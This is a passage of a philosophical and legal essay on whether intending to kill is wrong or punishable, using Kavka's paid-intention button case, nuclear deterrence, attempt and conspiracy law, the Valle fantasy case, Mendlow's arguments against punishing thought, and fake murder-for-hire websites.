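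The paid intention is unrealistic in a similar way. A stranger who promised to save a thousand people if you made yourself willing to commit murder would much more probably be a crook or a lunatic than a benefactor. Anyone who corrupted herself because she believed him would resemble the man who falls for the Devil's fraud. But an unrealistic case can still refute a principle that is supposed to have no exceptions. Kavka says much the same about N. If special deterrent situations never occur, he says, we have learned only that the principle depends on their not occurring.

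### Sinceria and Incertia

McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, believes that there are strong moral objections to nuclear deterrence, but that the most familiar one, which he calls the Deontologist's Argument, is mistaken. The argument has three premises: it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence requires a country to threaten; it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what is wrong; and deterrence requires that intention. The conclusion is that deterrence is wrong.

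McMahan asks whether the ban on the intention is absolute. If it is not, good enough consequences can outweigh it, and defenders of deterrence will say that peace is one. If it is absolute, he argues, then running a successful deterrent is just as wrong as using the weapons, which is absurd. Dworkin replies that two forbidden acts need not be equally wrong. Firing a pistol with five bullets in it at a baby is slightly less bad than firing one with six, but nobody may do either. This is a good reply to the charge of absurdity, though it does not deal with McMahan's other examples.

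In one of these, a hostile power threatens two countries. Sinceria's leaders sincerely intend to retaliate. Incertia's leaders have heard the Deontologist's Argument and have deliberately not decided what they would do. Their enemy senses this, so Incertia is more likely to be attacked. Suppose that Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance and would retaliate half the time. Sinceria then has a 1% chance of committing mass murder and Incertia has a 5% chance, yet the Deontologist's Argument condemns only Sinceria.

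McMahan concludes that we should worry less about the intention and more about the risk. He proposes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing something that it would be wrong to do. In the button case, a woman who never decides to press, but keeps the box on her kitchen table all winter while her bills go unpaid, may be a greater danger to the stranger than one who decides to press it and repents a few hours later.

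But risk does not fully explain why we blame people for their intentions. Suppose the offerer has secretly arranged to take the box away at one minute past midnight. The presser's intention then endangers nobody, yet she is no better than the man whose victim has a heart attack, and McMahan accepts that we blame people like him. His principle about risk helps us judge which policies are wrong, but we also need to know how much to blame somebody for an intention that was never going to hurt anyone.

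### Adultery in the heart

In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus says that a man who looks at a woman lustfully has already committed adultery in his heart. Mann (2009), in *The Guilty Mind*, takes the lustful look to be a sign that the man intends adultery, and derives from the passage the general principle that if it would be wrong to do something, intending to do it makes you as culpable as doing it would. Mann defends this principle on behalf of St Augustine, whom he calls Aurel, drawing in part on Peter Abelard.

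In one way the principle is much stronger than the wrongful intentions principle, which leaves open how bad a wrongful intention is. But it concerns only culpability. Someone could agree with Kavka that forming an intention was right, and still hold that the person who formed it is now as culpable as a murderer. (Mann also applies the idea to attempts that fail.)

Mann says that a person who intends to do something will do it if the opportunity arises. It is better to read this as meaning that she will do it unless she changes her mind. Taken literally, it implies that the presser who repents at breakfast never intended to press, because she let the opportunity pass. That can't be right, because what she intended at midnight does not depend on what she thinks over breakfast.

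On that reading, she was as culpable at midnight as if she had killed the stranger, and sparing him cannot make her less so. This is too harsh, because Mann's own Aurel accepts that a man whose vice overpowers him is less culpable if he at least tried to resist it. If he deserves some credit for trying, the presser should get more for succeeding.

Mann could answer that her repentance earns her separate credit without reducing her guilt for the intention. But suppose another woman had exactly the same intention at midnight and presses the button at three the next afternoon. She has had fifteen hours to think, the money is already hers, and she kills a man anyway. It is hard to believe that none of this adds to her blame. Kavka's milder thought, that the woman who repents has corrected a failing, seems closer to the truth. She has something to be ashamed of, but she is not as guilty as a murderer.

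Motives also cause difficulty. Mann describes two women who each provoke a violent relative to attack, so that they can shoot him and plead self-defence. Avaritia wants her victim's fortune, while Mercy wants to end the suffering of her dying father, who has asked for death. Both intend to kill, but most of us feel less coldly towards Mercy. Aurel concedes that greed is a vice, but thinks that having a vice is a small matter compared with acting on it. To judge the paid intention, we need to know whether it matters that an intention to kill serves a good cause.

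### Money kept and money spent on a thousand lives

An important difference between N and the presser is that N's intention, if it works, prevents the occasion for retaliation, while the presser's gets her paid by the offerer and leaves her still able to press the button. If she sincerely intends to press it, she probably will, and she cannot be relying on her conscience to stop her, so whatever makes the killing unlikely has to come from outside her.

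Suppose, then, that in the morning the offerer will draw a ball from a bag of a hundred, only one of which is black, and will take the box away unless he draws the black one. The presser knows this, but at midnight she can still intend to press the button if she gets the chance. There is a 1% chance that she will get it and kill the stranger. She gets the million dollars whichever ball he draws. In one version she keeps the money, and in the other she has arranged for it to save a thousand lives, either by curing people of a disease or by paying a ransom for hostages whom a gang will otherwise murder.

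| Kavka's restriction | She keeps the money | It cures a thousand people | It ransoms a thousand hostages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she preventing great harm? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will people probably suffer serious injustice if she does not act? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Is there only a small risk that she will deliberately kill? | Yes, 1% | Yes, 1% | Yes, 1% |

The presser who keeps the money fails Kavka's test, however small the risk. A utilitarian might reply that the pleasure a million dollars can buy outweighs a hundredth of a death. Kavka added his restrictions to avoid relying on such sums, since he doubts that we may do one person a serious injustice merely to benefit others. Doing so to benefit oneself is even harder to defend. Failing the test shows only that Kavka's argument does not excuse her, but nothing else in her situation does either, so we have no reason to make an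 exception to the wrongful intentions principle. She did wrong by forming the intention, even if the offerer draws a white ball and she never touches the box.

The presser who pays for a cure is a borderline case because the thousand patients will suffer a terrible harm, but perhaps not an injustice, unless somebody has wrongly kept the medicine from them. Most people who accept Kavka's argument about N will probably think this distinction matters less than the number of lives.

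The presser who ransoms the hostages passes all three tests. On average, her intention causes a hundredth of a death and saves a thousand lives. If the offerer were certain to leave the box, the comparison would still favor her intention, with one death against a thousand lives saved, but Kavka's argument would no longer apply to her, because she would probably kill an innocent man deliberately. Kavka gives no figure for how small the risk has to be.

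The stranger might still object. Dworkin would ask what the presser could say to him, since he did nothing to bring the risk on himself and cannot avoid it. Kavka thinks this asks too much, because we quarantine infectious people to protect others without having to show that those quarantined benefit. But the stranger can also object to the kind of risk. Kavka himself distinguishes a driver who speeds to hospital with a patient, and so deliberately risks killing someone, from a mild young man who joins a violent gang, and so risks becoming someone who kills deliberately. The presser is like the young man. If the offerer draws the black ball, the presser will kill the stranger after the hostages are free, when his death can help nobody.

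That would plainly be wrong, so Lewis's answer fits her case best. She was right to form the intention but would be wrong to carry it out. Mann's principle, strangely, makes her as culpable as a woman who kills a stranger for no reason, because by the afternoon there is no reason left and the principle takes no account of why she formed the intention.

If she is a decent person, she will also have to make herself worse before she can earn the ransom. If her conscience begins to trouble her at eleven o'clock, Kavka's view implies that she ought to suppress it until midnight. N has to stay vengeful for as long as its rival is dangerous, but the presser's wickedness is useless after midnight, and she should then lose it as soon as she can.

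## Deciding to press and never pressing: why the criminal law waits for an act

Someone who earns a million dollars by making herself ready to kill a stranger, and keeps the money, has done wrong even if she never touches the button. Whether she has committed a crime depends on how far she gets toward pressing it.

Suppose the offerer comes at six in the evening and leaves the box on her kitchen table, with its button under a locked glass dome. He will pay her if a scanner detects at midnight that she intends to press the button at three the next afternoon. She cares little enough about the stranger to be able to form that intention. At eight she decides to press, at nine she signs the contract, and at midnight the scanner detects her intention. At ten the next morning the offerer brings her the money and the key. At three she lifts the dome, reaches for the button, and stops with her finger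 an inch above it.

| What she does | English law | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the offer | No offence | No offence |
| Decides to press | No offence | No offence |
| Signs the contract | No offence, because she has not agreed to press | No offence, for the same reason |
| Takes the money and the key | No offence | No offence in taking the money, but keeping the box might be an attempt |
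| Reaches for the button | Probably attempted murder | Attempted murder |
| Stops | Still attempted murder, though she can expect a lighter sentence | A complete defence, if she stops for good and of her own accord |

The foreword to the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) lists thirty-four state codes that it influenced to some degree.

### Deciding and signing

Under section 2.01 of the Code, nobody is guilty of an offence unless his liability rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or a failure to do something he was able to do. UMKC's *Model Penal Code*, a law school's selection from the text, gives the definition of an act as "a bodily movement", which excludes her decision at eight o'clock. Her failure to change her mind does not help a prosecutor either, because a failure normally counts only if the law required her to act, and no law requires people to give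 up their intentions.

A bodily movement also doesn't meet the criminal law's requirement of an act unless it is connected to the crime. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the drinker grits his teeth and mutters that he will drink the toxin. If the woman at the button mutters that she will press it, a neighbour who overhears has some evidence of her intention, but the muttering brings the stranger no closer to death.

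Signing the contract looks more serious because the law can punish people for agreeing to commit a crime that they never carry out. In English law, two people conspire if they agree on a course of conduct that, carried out as they intend, will necessarily involve an offence by one of them. Section 5.03 of the Code is similar, and requires that they make the agreement with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. If the offerer had hired her to press the button, both would have been guilty of conspiracy as soon as they agreed, even if she had changed her mind before he reached the street.

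Kavka's contract does not require her to press. She and the offerer can perform every term of it without the stranger being killed. She intends to press, but she has not agreed with the offerer that she will. Similarly, a man who borrows from a bank and plans to spend the money on poison has not conspired with the bank, even if the manager guesses his plan. The answer would change if the contract were a sham and both of them understood that the offerer was really paying her to kill. A jury could infer that agreement from their conduct, whatever the contract's written terms.

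The man who makes the offer is at greater legal risk than the woman who receives it. If he offers her money to press the button, as in the plain button case, he is guilty before she answers. The Code calls this solicitation, and in England the Offences against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to propose a murder to anyone. In the paid intention case, he asks her only to intend to press. If he is merely curious and would prefer the stranger to live, he lacks the purpose that the Code requires for solicitation. English law is broader, because under the Serious Crime Act 2007 a person commits an offence if he does something that could help another person commit a crime, believing that the other person will commit it and that his act will help. He probably commits that offence when he hands her the key at ten, having seen the scanner's result, even though she has not yet committed any offence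 herself.

### Preparation and attempt

If the scanner is reliable, the million dollars in her account is very strong evidence that she intended to kill, but accepting it is not part of an attempt. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, she must do something "more than merely preparatory" to the crime, and taking the money does not even prepare for it. The Code's test, as given in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, is whether she has taken a "substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate" in the crime. New Hampshire adopted a version of this test, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Inchoate Crimes* defines a substantial step as conduct that is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The payment corroborates her purpose very strongly, but it does not meet the test because it is not a step towards killing anybody.

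Keeping the box might be a substantial step. The Model Penal Code lists conduct that can count as one if it strongly corroborates the person's purpose, and the list includes possessing materials specially designed for the crime. A button that does nothing except kill people fits that description. Possession also satisfies the act requirement if she knows she has the thing and has had time to get rid of it. An American prosecutor could therefore argue that she was attempting murder by mid-morning. The argument would be stronger if she had fetched the box, as Norma did from the dumpster in the television version.

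The drafters of the Code wanted it to cover conduct this early. Their commentary, quoted in vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, describes courts as torn between asking how dangerous the conduct was and how dangerous the person was. The drafters thought the proper focus was "the actor's disposition". On this approach, an act matters largely because it shows that she is the sort of person who will go through with a crime.

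English courts pay more attention to how much the defendant has left to do. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had entered a school's lavatory block with a knife, rope and tape, apparently to kidnap a child. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil. In *R v Jones* (1990), a man got into his rival's car and pointed a loaded shotgun at him. He still had to release the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it, but the court upheld his conviction for attempted murder. The presser has only to push, so a jury could easily convict her. The case is less clear if she has unlocked the dome but has not yet reached for the button.

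She must also intend to kill, which a jury may infer if she knew that the stranger was virtually certain to die. Norma could at least say that she only wanted the money, but this presser can't say that because she has had the money since ten o'clock.

### Stopping

English law has no defence for a person who gives up after going far enough to be guilty of an attempt. Under the Code, renunciation is a full defence if it is voluntary and complete. According to Open Casebook, it is not voluntary if the person stops because something new has made the crime harder to commit or increased her chance of being caught. It is not complete if she is only waiting for a better time or has decided to target a similar victim instead.

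So the presser has no defence if she stops because a police car has pulled up outside, or because she would rather press the button on Friday. She does have a defence if she thinks about the stranger and cannot bear to kill him. She also seems to have one if she merely realises that she already has the money and will gain nothing by pressing.

*Attempts and Renunciations* (2015), a law journal article, argues for a complete defence that is open even to people who do not stop for moral reasons. This is presumably better for the stranger, because a selfish woman with her finger over the button would have less reason to take it away if only the remorseful could use the defence. The article concedes that people who escape conviction for an attempt might still deserve some punishment for the risk they created. This seems right, since a woman who stops an inch above the button has put the stranger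 in more danger than one who never left her chair. English judges can reach a similar result by passing a lighter sentence, though a rule that offered the woman more for stopping might protect the stranger better.

### Ulpian's maxim and the king's death

The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote in the early third century that nobody is punished for a thought. English law required an act even when the crime was planning the king's death. The Treason Act of 1351 made it treason to "compass or imagine" his death, whether or not he came to harm, but it required proof of the plan by an "open deed", which lawyers came to call an overt act. When the men responsible for beheading Charles I stood trial in 1660, they were charged with compassing his death, and the beheading served as the overt act.

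Prosecutors have sometimes relied on slighter acts. In 1683 they convicted the politician Algernon Sidney of treason partly on the basis of an unpublished manuscript found in his study, which argued that subjects may resist a tyrant. Judge Jeffreys held that writing was an act. Sidney was executed, and Parliament reversed the conviction six years later. An act requirement gives little protection if almost any act satisfies it, which is also a reason to be wary of convicting the presser for keeping a box that someone else put on her table.

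For crimes against ordinary people, the law long made the opposite mistake. vLex's *§ 27.02 General Principles* dates the general offence of attempt only to 1784, and quotes the remark that until then "a miss was as good as a mile". The case that year concerned a man who had left a lighted candle in a house to burn it down. Lord Mansfield said that an act resting in "bare intention" was not punishable, but once the man had done something, the court could judge the act together with the intention behind it.

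### Fantasy and intention in United States v. Valle

The oldest explanation for waiting for an act is that nobody can see into another person's mind. Mendlow recounts in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018) that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought a fixed design to commit a crime almost as heinous as committing it. But Blackstone also held that an earthly court can know a person's intentions only through outward actions, and that it cannot punish what it cannot know.

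The prosecution of Gilberto Valle shows how hard it can be to know whether someone has formed a criminal intent. Valle, a New York police officer with no criminal record, spent his nights on a fetish website, discussing with strangers how they would kidnap, torture and eat women he knew. His wife, who was one of those women, found the messages and went to the authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge, Paul Gardephe, acquitted him because no rational jury could find that "criminal intent ha[d] crystallized", in the words quoted in Hall Approved's *United States v. Valle*. The Second Circuit agreed by two to one in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015).

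Valle had written to twenty-four people on the site. Investigators concluded that he was playing a role with twenty-one of them but was serious with the other three. The judges could find no real difference between the two groups of messages. In both, he discussed dates and prices, claimed to have watched the women, and described equipment he did not own, including a human-sized oven. One evening he used a supposedly real conversation to plot a woman's kidnapping, and an hour later he plotted to kidnap the same woman in a conversation that the prosecution accepted was fantasy. He also agreed to abduct one woman in Manhattan and another in Ohio on the same day he was to lure his wife to India or Pakistan. When the dates came, he did nothing, and he and his correspondents moved on to somebody else.

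The prosecution's best evidence concerned a college friend in Maryland. Valle wrote a "blueprint" for abducting her, searched online for how to use chloroform, and had lunch with her the same month. The dissenting judge thought a jury could convict him on this. But the majority noted that Valle had brought his wife and baby to the lunch. His correspondent had asked more than once for the friend's address, but Valle never gave it. Most of the personal details in the blueprint were false.

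A later case had the opposite outcome. According to FindLaw, a defendant named Asch also said he had only been fantasising about a kidnapping. But he had discussed the plan by telephone and crossed state lines to meet one of the others and look at places to dump a body. The court held that a reasonable jury could find he meant it.

The judges in Valle wrote that they were reluctant to let the government punish people for thoughts rather than actions, but they did not have to decide whether a proven intention would be enough. The charge was conspiracy, where the act is a genuine agreement, and they found proof of neither the agreement nor the intention. Their reasons help to distinguish intending from imagining. Mendlow says that a person who intends to kill is committed to watching for a chance, taking it when she can, and avoiding anything that would make the killing impossible. Someone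 who is only fantasising can let the planned date pass. If a person has imagined pressing the button all evening but has booked a dentist appointment for the time she would need to press it, she probably does not intend to press it.

### Could a scanner settle it?

Mendlow thinks Blackstone exaggerates the difficulty of knowing what people intend. We often know before they have done anything about it, because they tell us and usually keep their word. Prosecutors also have to prove intentions that nobody has carried out. A federal statute punishes carjacking "with the intent to cause death", and the Supreme Court has held that an intention to kill if the driver resists is enough. The prosecution can prove that intention from the carjacker's diary or from what he told an accomplice, even if he hoped not to kill and took no step towards it. This shows that such an intention can be proved, but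 because the carjacker has also stolen a car, it leaves open whether the intention alone could be punished.

An act may even be worse evidence of intention than a confession. Mendlow borrows an example from the lawyer Glanville Williams, in which a man walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and strikes a match. He may want to smoke or to burn the haystack. If he later confesses that he wanted to burn it, and we believe him, we learn more about his intention than we could have from seeing him strike the match.

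In the paid intention case, the scanner removes the difficulty of proving the intention. If that difficulty were the only reason for waiting, the police should arrest the presser at one minute past midnight. Most people would hesitate to do that, which suggests we have some other reason.

Another common reason for requiring an act is that a law against bad thoughts would be oppressive. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen said that it would make criminals of all mankind, and H. L. A. Hart feared "vast incursions into individual privacy and liberty". Mendlow answers that life would also be intolerable if the state punished every unkind act, yet we still punish some acts. A legislature could limit such a law to firm intentions to kill.

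That is a good reply to Stephen but a weaker one to Hart, because the police would still have to question many innocent people to find the few who had such intentions. The legal philosopher Antony Duff worries that even punishing people for the first small step towards a crime would encourage the police to rely on confessions, some of which would be false. But neither worry explains why it would be wrong to punish this presser, who invited the scanner into her home and signed a form.

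Herbert Morris imagined a legal system that punished people only for intentions and never for acts. He argued that it would differ in several important ways from anything we would recognise as law. The argument has some appeal, because we expect the law mainly to tell people what they may do to one another, and someone who decides to press the button but never does has done nothing to the stranger that the law forbids. Douglas Husak, whom Mendlow quotes, finds Morris somewhat convincing about such a system, but objects that the argument does not explain what is wrong with every statute that punishes intentions. For example, a single statute against intending murder could exist alongside all our ordinary laws.

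### Whether she deserves blame yet

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan deny that the presser is culpable for her intention. In their view, a person becomes culpable only when she "unleashes" a risk that she can no longer fully control. Until the presser pushes the button, she can still make the stranger perfectly safe by changing her mind. This line is clear and has a good reason behind it. It also falls later than the line in English or American law, since it implies that she is not culpable even with her finger an inch from the button.

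Mendlow replies that people cannot easily drop an intention. Once we decide something, we tend to remember our reasons as better than they were and to give too little weight to evidence against them. A person who intends to kill and has the means may therefore be at least as dangerous as a reckless driver, whom we punish without hesitation. He also points out that we would condemn someone who seized the nuclear launch codes, even if she alone could decide whether to use them.

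Mendlow adds that an intention to kill wrongs the intended victim even when it creates no risk, because it aims at his death. If it did not wrong him, the stranger could think badly of the would-be killer's character, but he could not resent her for forming the intention or demand an apology. Yet his resentment seems justified. Alexander and Ferzan may still be right that she deserves less blame than she would after pressing the button, and Mendlow accepts this.

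Mendlow argues that a conclusive moral reason not to kill someone is ordinarily also a conclusive reason not to intend to kill him. He makes one surprising exception, in a footnote that adapts Kavka's case so that the billionaire pays a million dollars for an intention to kill. You still have a conclusive reason not to kill, he says, but your reason not to intend to kill is "defeated". This is one of the few published versions of the paid intention case, and his verdict seems too generous. He does not say that the money will save anyone. If a private fortune cannot justify a small risk of killing the stranger, it is hard to see how it could justify making oneself ready to kill him.

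Gideon Yaffe argues in *Attempts* (2010) that if the state may forbid an act, it may also forbid trying to do it. On his account, a person tries when her intention both commits her to the act and guides what she does. At eight o'clock the presser is committed, but her intention does not guide her movements until she reaches for the button. This explains why an attempt takes more than a decision, without assuming that the decision is harmless. But someone who wanted to punish intentions could accept everything Yaffe says about trying, so his account does not show that the law must be limited to acts and attempts.

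### What people say about bare intentions

Most psychological research on intention and blame concerns people who have acted. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, reports that judgements of wrongness depend mostly on what the person wanted and believed, while blame and punishment also depend on what happened. People judge a failed attempt to harm someone to be just as wrong as a successful one. This suggests that they would see little difference in wrongness between pressing a button that works and pressing one that fails, but both cases involve pressing, unlike a decision that is never acted on.

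In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), Paul Robinson and John Darley asked ordinary people how much punishment would-be offenders deserved at various stages of a crime. The respondents assigned little or none to those who had only decided to commit the crime, and much more to those who had come close to committing it. They also put the main threshold for punishment later than the Code does. If the respondents were typical, few people would want to convict the presser for keeping the box, but most would want to punish her once she reached for the button.

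People may still think badly of someone who has only had a bad thought. Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin reported in 2001 that American Protestants and Jews judged bad actions about equally, but Protestants judged people more harshly for merely thinking about having an affair or harming an animal. This was partly because Protestants were more likely to believe that people can control such thoughts and that the thoughts lead to action. The study is only indirect evidence about how people judge someone who decides to press the button, because thinking about an affair is different from deciding to have one. It also asked about morality, and people can consider a thought immoral without wanting the law to punish it.

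Kupfer and colleagues also describe research in which people disliked the character of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even though they thought the killing was right. Robinson and Darley's participants may likewise have thought that someone who had only decided to commit a crime was wicked but should not be punished.

### A chance to change her mind

Duff argues that the law should leave people time to repent. If the state treats someone who has decided to press the button as a responsible person, it must treat her as someone who can still respond to reasons. A policeman may visit her before she presses it and remind her that killing is wrong, or that murderers go to prison. But if he arrests her for her intention, he treats her as someone who will not listen. Duff thinks this is disrespectful even if the policeman has little hope of persuading her.

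This fits the woman who decides to press the button and repents over breakfast. If her intention had been a crime, she would already have been guilty when she changed her mind. But the law could still acquit anyone who gave up the intention before the police arrived, much as the Code acquits people who renounce an attempt.

Mendlow objects that Duff assumes what he needs to prove. Duff treats the intention as an early stage of a wrong that the presser has yet to commit, which would make it too soon to punish her. If forming the intention already wrongs the stranger, she does not need a further chance to avoid doing wrong. Mendlow also doubts that it is respectful to go on hoping she will change her mind. Suppose her friends have argued with her all night and she still intends to press the button. We might show more respect for her ability to decide by believing that she will do what she says.

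Duff has suggested to Mendlow that the state should at least wait to punish someone who has decided to press the button until she has begun to commit the main wrong, which here is the killing. Mendlow replies that this would probably rule out punishing many ordinary attempts too. Duff's argument is still a good reason to be slow to punish intentions, but a weaker reason never to punish them.

### Mendlow on mind control

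Mendlow thinks that some intentions are dangerous, blameworthy and provable, and that punishing them would nevertheless always be unjust. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state may punish a kind of wrongdoing only if it may, in principle, use force to stop it simply because it is wrong.
2. To stop a thought by force, the state would have to interfere directly with someone's mind.
3. People have a right to mental integrity, and the state violates it by interfering with a thought simply because the thought is wrong.
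4. So the state may not punish people for their thoughts.

Mendlow calls the first step the Enforceability Constraint. If a man is illegally selling loose cigarettes, the police may take them out of his hand. Sometimes they may not use the force they would need. For example, they may not fell a tree and paralyse a man to stop him making drugs in a treehouse, even if there is no other way. But that is because he has a right not to be paralysed, and he still has no right to make the drugs.

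We can test the third step by imagining a device that finds the presser's intention at midnight and removes it without pain or side effects. Kavka's scanner can already find the intention. Mendlow thinks that using the device merely because her intention is wicked would violate her rights, and that threatening her with prison for the intention is an indirect way of doing the same thing.

Mendlow allows the state to interfere with people's minds to protect the public. The police may use a stun grenade on a terrorist who is about to set off a bomb, even though the grenade works by disrupting his intention. So they might be justified in using the device on the presser if nothing else could save the stranger. On Mendlow's view, that would still not entitle the state to punish her.

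The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Mendlow does not claim to have fully defended. He points out that no existing crime breaks the rule, but a law against intending murder would be new, so its supporters can say that it would be the first exception. He also argues that if you have a right to do something, even something wrong, the state violates that right by stopping you or by doing something terrible to you afterwards. This is persuasive when the punishment is prison, but Mendlow admits that it may not rule out lighter penalties, so it might not prevent a court from taking away the million dollars.

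Mendlow says that the state may punish only what it may control. *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019) accepts that punishing and controlling are connected but reverses the connection, so that the state may control only what it may punish. If that is right, the fact that the state may not control thoughts cannot explain why it may not punish them.

Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, also defends this immunity, but on the ground that people have a basic interest in thinking for themselves. Thinking partly consists in believing and intending whatever one takes to be warranted, even when one is mistaken. This argument explains well why we should not punish a man who has argued himself into a wicked plan. It fits the presser less well, because she formed her intention for money, without concluding that killing the stranger was warranted.

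A legislature might try to avoid the problem by making it a crime to accept money for an intention to kill. Taking the money is an act, so the statute would meet the act requirement. But taking money is harmless in itself, and only her intention at midnight would make her a criminal. In the later essay *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020), Mendlow takes seriously the complaint that some terrorism and hate crime laws already punish people for malevolent intentions while claiming to punish their conduct.

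The police can protect the stranger without such a statute. Mendlow's argument still allows them to question the presser, try to talk her out of it, follow her, take the box away, and stop her if she reaches for the button.

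## The button that is not connected: failed killings and fake murder-for-hire websites

This time the presser pushes the button, believing that a stranger will die, and the offerer pays her. A week later the police open the box and find no wire, transmitter or battery, so nobody has died. A court in England, or in a state that follows the Model Penal Code, could still convict her of attempted murder. Her sentence would probably be lighter than if the box had worked, although she had nothing to do with how the offerer built it.

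### The facts as she believed them

Lawyers long argued about whether anyone can be guilty of attempting the impossible. The Model Penal Code's drafters settled the question by judging people on the facts as they believed them to be. Under section 5.01 (reproduced with the official notes by Legal Tools, an online library of legal documents), a person commits an attempt by purposely doing what would be a crime if the circumstances were as they believed. For a crime that requires a result, such as murder, it is enough to act "with the belief that it will cause such result". The presser has done everything she thought necessary to kill the stranger. Wanting only the money does not help her, because her belief that the stranger would die is enough.

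A presser who thinks there is an even chance that the button works neither aims at the death nor believes that it will happen. If the stranger dies, a jury could convict her of murder for her extreme indifference to human life. If the button turns out not to be connected, she has not attempted murder and may not have committed any serious crime. So under the Code, a confident presser is a criminal whether or not the button is connected, but a doubtful one may be a criminal only if it is.

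The Code's defence of renunciation has a similar oddity. Someone who has finished her part in a crime can still use the defence if she repents and prevents the harm. If the button started a one-hour timer and the presser ran back to cut the cable, she would have a defence. If the box was empty and she telephoned the offerer to beg him to call off the killing, she would have repented just as sincerely. But on a literal reading she may have no defence, because there was no harm for her to prevent.

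### A video recorder and a suitcase of snuff

English law reached the same position later. In the 1970s the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that some attempts to commit impossible offences were not crimes. Parliament responded with the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, under which a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts made the full offence impossible. If her intention would have been criminal on the facts as she believed them to be, the court must treat it as criminal.

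The Lords nevertheless avoided applying the Act to a Mrs Ryan, who had bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen. The courts had to assume that it was not. LCCSA's *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) records that the judges held on 9 May 1985 that her belief was not enough to convict her of attempting to handle stolen goods. Lord Bridge, who wrote one of the two leading opinions, said that the purchase, considered objectively, was perfectly proper. He was worried about convicting a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, thinking that it is someone else's, or a dealer who sells a genuine Picasso that he believes is a fake. He thought that only the mind is guilty in such cases, but that a pickpocket who puts his hand into an empty pocket commits a guilty act.

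By this reasoning, the person who pressed the button might have escaped conviction, because pressing a button on an empty box is about as innocent as an act can be.

The House of Lords overruled its decision in Mrs Ryan's case a year and six days later, in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). The defendant had agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and pass on the contents. When customs officers arrested him with a package of powder, he confessed that he had believed it was heroin or cannabis, but chemists found that it was snuff or something equally harmless. The Lords upheld his conviction for attempting to deal in prohibited drugs, and Lord Bridge said that his own earlier judgment had been wrong.

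Lord Bridge now thought that nobody could sensibly separate innocent acts from guilty ones without considering what the person intended. If an attempt fails and no offence results, the act itself is always objectively innocent as far as the criminal law is concerned. He imagined a man who plunges a knife into a bolster on his own bed. The man is attempting murder if he mistakes the bolster for his enemy, but he is only damaging his own bedding if he knows what it is. Similarly, we can't tell whether the pickpocket's act is any guiltier than Mrs Ryan's purchase until we know what he intended.

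Lord Bridge also considered whether the court could save the earlier decision by asking what each defendant mainly wanted. Mrs Ryan wanted a cheap recorder, and her belief that it was stolen was incidental, whereas Mr Shivpuri wanted to deliver drugs. This distinction would help Norma, who mainly wanted $50,000. Lord Bridge rejected it because, if the recorder really had been stolen and Mrs Ryan had known it, she could not have defended herself by saying that she bought it for the price. Norma could not have used that defence if the button had worked, so she should not be able to use it when the button is not connected.

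Lord Hailsham agreed that the court should abandon the earlier decision. He would have upheld the conviction even if it could not, because Mr Shivpuri, unlike Mrs Ryan, had meant all along to break the law. Lord Hailsham had helped to write the 1970s decision and had hoped that the Act would end its influence. He was dismayed to find that the decision's ghost "was still clanking its philosophical chains about the field".

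The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, had already discussed both the umbrella and the recorder. It accepted that the people involved would in theory be guilty, but thought that nobody would complain about them or prosecute them. As Lord Bridge noted, Mrs Ryan's case showed that this was too optimistic.

### Pins in a doll

A mysterious box that kills a stranger through no visible mechanism is not very different from magic. Suppose a man sticks a pin into a wax doll, sincerely believing that this will stop his enemy's heart. He intends to kill, and he has done the last thing he thinks he needs to do. If we judge him on the facts as he believed them, he has attempted murder. The 1981 Act contains no exception for him, so in England he would have to rely on the good sense of prosecutors. (If he merely made a wish, like Chateaubriand, he would be safe, since a wish is not an act.)

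Section 5.05 of the Code applies when a defendant's conduct is so inherently unlikely to lead to a crime that "neither such conduct nor the actor presents a public danger" serious enough for the usual penalty. The judge must then sentence him for a lesser offence or, in extreme cases, may dismiss the prosecution. Pennsylvania's version, in Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Statutes*, allows dismissal but omits the lesser sentence. In Arkansas, according to PocketLaw's *Mitigation*, the defendant has a complete defence if the method was inherently unlikely to work and neither he nor his conduct is dangerous enough to justify punishment.

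The man with the doll easily passes the first half of this test. Whether he passes the second half depends on what he will do when he sees that his enemy is still alive. He is harmless if he trusts in curses and would never touch a gun, but not if he tried a curse first because it was easier.

It is harder to say whether the woman who pressed the unconnected button should receive leniency. Her empty box could not kill anyone, but she believed the person who offered it, and the next person who makes her an offer may be telling the truth. However, the experiments on pushing and switches suggest that some people who would press a button would recoil from using a knife, so she may be dangerous only if someone brings her an easy method. That is still a danger, because telephoning a contract killer takes no more physical effort than pressing a button. A judge could reasonably dismiss the case against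 the man who trusts only in curses and refuse to dismiss hers.

### Besa Mafia

The nearest real equivalent to the unconnected button is Besa Mafia, a website that advertised contract killings in 2016. People sent it money, believing that a person they would never meet would kill someone far away. The site was a fraud. Experts cited in *GUILTY*, a report by the Minnesota television station FOX 9, said that it never carried out a killing.

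The buyers were in some ways worse than Norma. They chose their victims, and death was plainly their goal, since they paid for it while she was paid to cause one. But like her, they had only someone else's word that the mechanism would work, and they expected to be elsewhere when it did.

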